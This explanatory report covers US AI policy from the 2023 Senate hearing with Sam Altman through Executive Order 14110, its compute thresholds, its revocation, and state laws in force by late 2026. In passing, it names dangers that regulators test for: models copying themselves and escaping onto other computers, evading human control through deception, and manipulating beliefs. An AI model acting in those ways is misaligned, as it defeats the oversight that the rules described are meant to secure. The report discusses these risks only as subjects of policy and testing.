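Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened the hearing by playing a recording that ChatGPT had scripted and voice-cloning software had produced in his voice. Three witnesses then testified under oath before his subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of current AI methods. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

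Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example to check whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

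Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where he would set the threshold for requiring a license. Altman said the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest measure, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. That is closer to what lawmakers care about but harder to apply, because a company can estimate computation before training starts but may have to test the trained model to learn what it can do.

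Marcus proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs, in which a developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before offering it to, say, 100 million people. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus also wanted public money for research into more trustworthy AI. Both men thought an agency was needed, but their schemes would cover different systems. A weak but popular chatbot that gave bad medical advice would need Marcus's review but might not need Altman's licence, while a very capable model that a company kept for its own use might need only the licence.

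Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, companies would have to test the systems used for them for bias, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, because existing regulators covered many of the problems. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Senator Cory Booker questioned her, she also accepted that a specialised agency might be needed.

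Senator Mazie Hirono found a weakness in IBM's approach of regulating AI by use: the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its developer can't easily say in advance which use to regulate. Rules by use work better for a system that a company buys for one purpose, such as screening job applicants. Existing agencies can also begin enforcing them at once, and Montgomery warned that companies should answer for present harms "agency or no agency".

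Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, expected the companies to end up controlling any new agency that regulated them, and preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, said the companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked enough scientific expertise. Altman said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with more room for start-ups and open-source developers. This partly answers the suspicion that he wanted licences to keep competitors out, though a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would then need permission from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design.

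The senators spent little time on extreme risks. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear, and Altman said only that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Near the end, Hawley listed the dangers as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Talk of extinction did not displace discussion of present harms that morning, although the extinction statement was still two weeks away.

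### The AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced a series of AI Insight Forums, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for a technology changing this quickly. He hosted the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records the guests and reconstructs the discussions from statements and interviews.

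Nine forums took place between 13 September and 6 December. The first was a general opening session, and the subjects of the others included innovation, jobs, elections, copyright, "doomsday scenarios" and national security. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, put the number of guests at 165. That matches Miller's count of 127 for the first seven forums, 17 for the eighth and 21 for the ninth. Two speakers came twice, so the number of different people was probably a little lower.

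The public and press could not attend, which looked worse because the first guest list included Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Nvidia, along with a few ethics researchers. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I.* (Lazzaro, 2023) quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who said it was a room for staffers who wanted "pictures with tech industry AI celebrities".

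Mike Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso, attended the seventh forum and defended the closed doors. He told Lazzaro that there was no reason to perform without cameras, and that the senators asked well-informed questions while about 80 congressional staff took notes. He also thought the guest list had improved, with "a lot of folks who do real work" by the end. As a guest from the industry, Capps had reason to think well of the format, but his point about cameras is fair. The closed doors also meant that voters could not hear what executives told senators in private and compare it with what they said in public.

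The wider guest list was still uneven. Unions supplied 13 of the first 127 guests. At the national security forum, two civil-liberties groups and one union joined a group of mostly technology and defence companies, many of which wanted the government to spend more on military AI. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, told them that "billions and billions" of taxpayers' dollars needed strict oversight.

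Schumer began the eighth forum by giving each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) ends in disaster. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks, gave a double-digit percentage. Several guests said zero. Stuart Russell noticed that the zeros came almost entirely from people with a financial interest in AI. He rejected the question because, in his view, the outcome depends on what people decide to do and isn't something to forecast like the weather.

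Russell was a participant on one side of the argument, and with only 17 guests the pattern he observed may not mean much. People who think AI is safe are also more likely to invest in it, so the belief may have come before the investment. Other guests wanted to start with discrimination and disinformation. Okezue Bell, president of the youth group Fidutam, argued that these could grow into much larger dangers if nobody dealt with them.

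After the session on elections, Schumer said the goal had been to understand the problem better, not to find a single solution (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Fifth AI Insight Forum*, 2023). He also said Congress had to act quickly because the 2024 elections would be the first national elections with generative AI widely available. When the forums ended, Rounds told reporters that it was the committees' turn to draft bills.

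In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI and left most regulation to the committees. Congress did not pass the comprehensive law Schumer had wanted, but it did pass narrower measures, notably the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. That law went through the ordinary committee process, which Schumer had considered too slow.

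### Politico's report on congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico published a news investigation, separate from DFD, into who was paying for AI expertise in Congress. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its findings for Fortune. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject, and Blumenthal's had come directly from OpenAI.

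Critics told Politico this was a conflict of interest. They feared the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. Lazzaro shared their concern and included no reply from Open Philanthropy, the fellows or the senators. She did note that the arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profit organisations pay the salaries of people working in government.

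Such fellowships have a reasonable justification. Blumenthal had said in May that government would fail without scientific expertise, and outside funding is one way for a Senate office to get that expertise. The visible results also don't fit the accusation well. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences for AI developers, which would have restricted the companies, and only one of Schumer's nine forums dealt mainly with extreme risks.

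However, a fellow may have the most influence over the wording of a bill or whom a senator meets, and outsiders rarely see either. The article is good evidence that one funder had unusual access to the people writing AI policy, but weaker evidence that this access changed what they wrote.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, without waiting for Congress. The order directed dozens of actions across the federal government, but most of it concerned matters other than catastrophe. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) describes sections on visas for AI specialists, competition, workers and the labelling of AI-generated content. At the signing, Biden also promised guidance to stop biased software from deciding who gets housing, benefits or a job (Biden administration, *Remarks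 on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023).

The order's strongest demands on AI companies, in section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Biden compared this use of the law to mobilising for war and producing Covid vaccines. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023).

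The order's full definition, available on govinfo, the government's document archive, covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The model also had to be capable of tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it was. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Loss of control had hardly come up at the May hearing. A model still met the definition if the company added safeguards that stopped users from reaching those abilities.

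These companies had to tell the government about three things:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done about them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any red-team tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

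Section 4.2 of the order required companies only to report their test results to the government. Biden overstated this when he signed the order, saying companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and share "independent" test results. A company could run its own tests, get alarming results, report them and still release the model without violating Section 4.2. Altman's proposal in May had gone further, with an agency that could refuse licences and outside auditors who would check the tests.

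Some critics objected even to a duty to report. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority, because earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for physical shortages and production crises. The objection is serious, since reporting on software tests is very different from making vaccines. The administration's best answer was in the order itself, which tied the reports to the supply of reliable AI for national defence and critical infrastructure. An act of Congress would have removed the doubt about his authority, and Biden said at the signing that "we still need Congress to act".

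### Would GPT-4 have counted?

The order used the amount of computation as a quick way to decide who had to report until the Commerce Department could set a better test. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a fifth of the general threshold for reporting. That is an outside estimate, but the true figure would have to be nearly five times higher for GPT-4 to reach the threshold. A lab could therefore have trained a model with four times GPT-4's computation, well past the pause letter's limit, and stayed below the general threshold.

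The European Union's AI Act set its own threshold at 10²⁵, which GPT-4 exceeds by a factor of two. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) said he thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, roughly the cost of reaching the US threshold, while many had spent the $10 million that corresponded to the European one. GPT-4 trained on older chips that did less work per dollar, which is why the cost Thompson quoted for it seems to conflict with these figures.

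A separate threshold applied to hardware. Anyone with a cluster of connected machines in one data centre that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Chips never run at full speed throughout training, and at 40 percent it would take about 29 days. The government would therefore have known who could train a very large model, even if nobody had announced one.

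Few finished models, if any, seem to have passed the general threshold while the order was in force. Epoch AI estimates that the first to pass it was Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. The rule may still have had an effect, because companies also had to report training that was planned or under way.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two public models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in April 2025 and projected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold also becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve. The order allowed for these changes by requiring the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly.

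### Revocation and the law in late 2026

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through a clause in Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code on Counsel Stack. A second Trump order, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the revoked order. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, which is another reason Biden had asked Congress for a law.

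Altman's public position also changed. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate for a hearing about competition with China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, described a largely friendly audience. According to thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", though he had proposed something very similar two years earlier. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also saw a notable shift among the industry's leaders. Altman had already told senators in 2023 that rules might let China catch up, but he presented this then as a risk to manage while building a licensing system. By September 2026 he was endorsing a slowdown.

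As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the most capable models, and no federal agency licensed them. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. States have moved faster. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that December Trump responded by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

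California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, revives part of Biden's approach, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits from 2028, a first for any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked the Senate for independent audits in May 2023, almost five years before the Illinois requirement begins.
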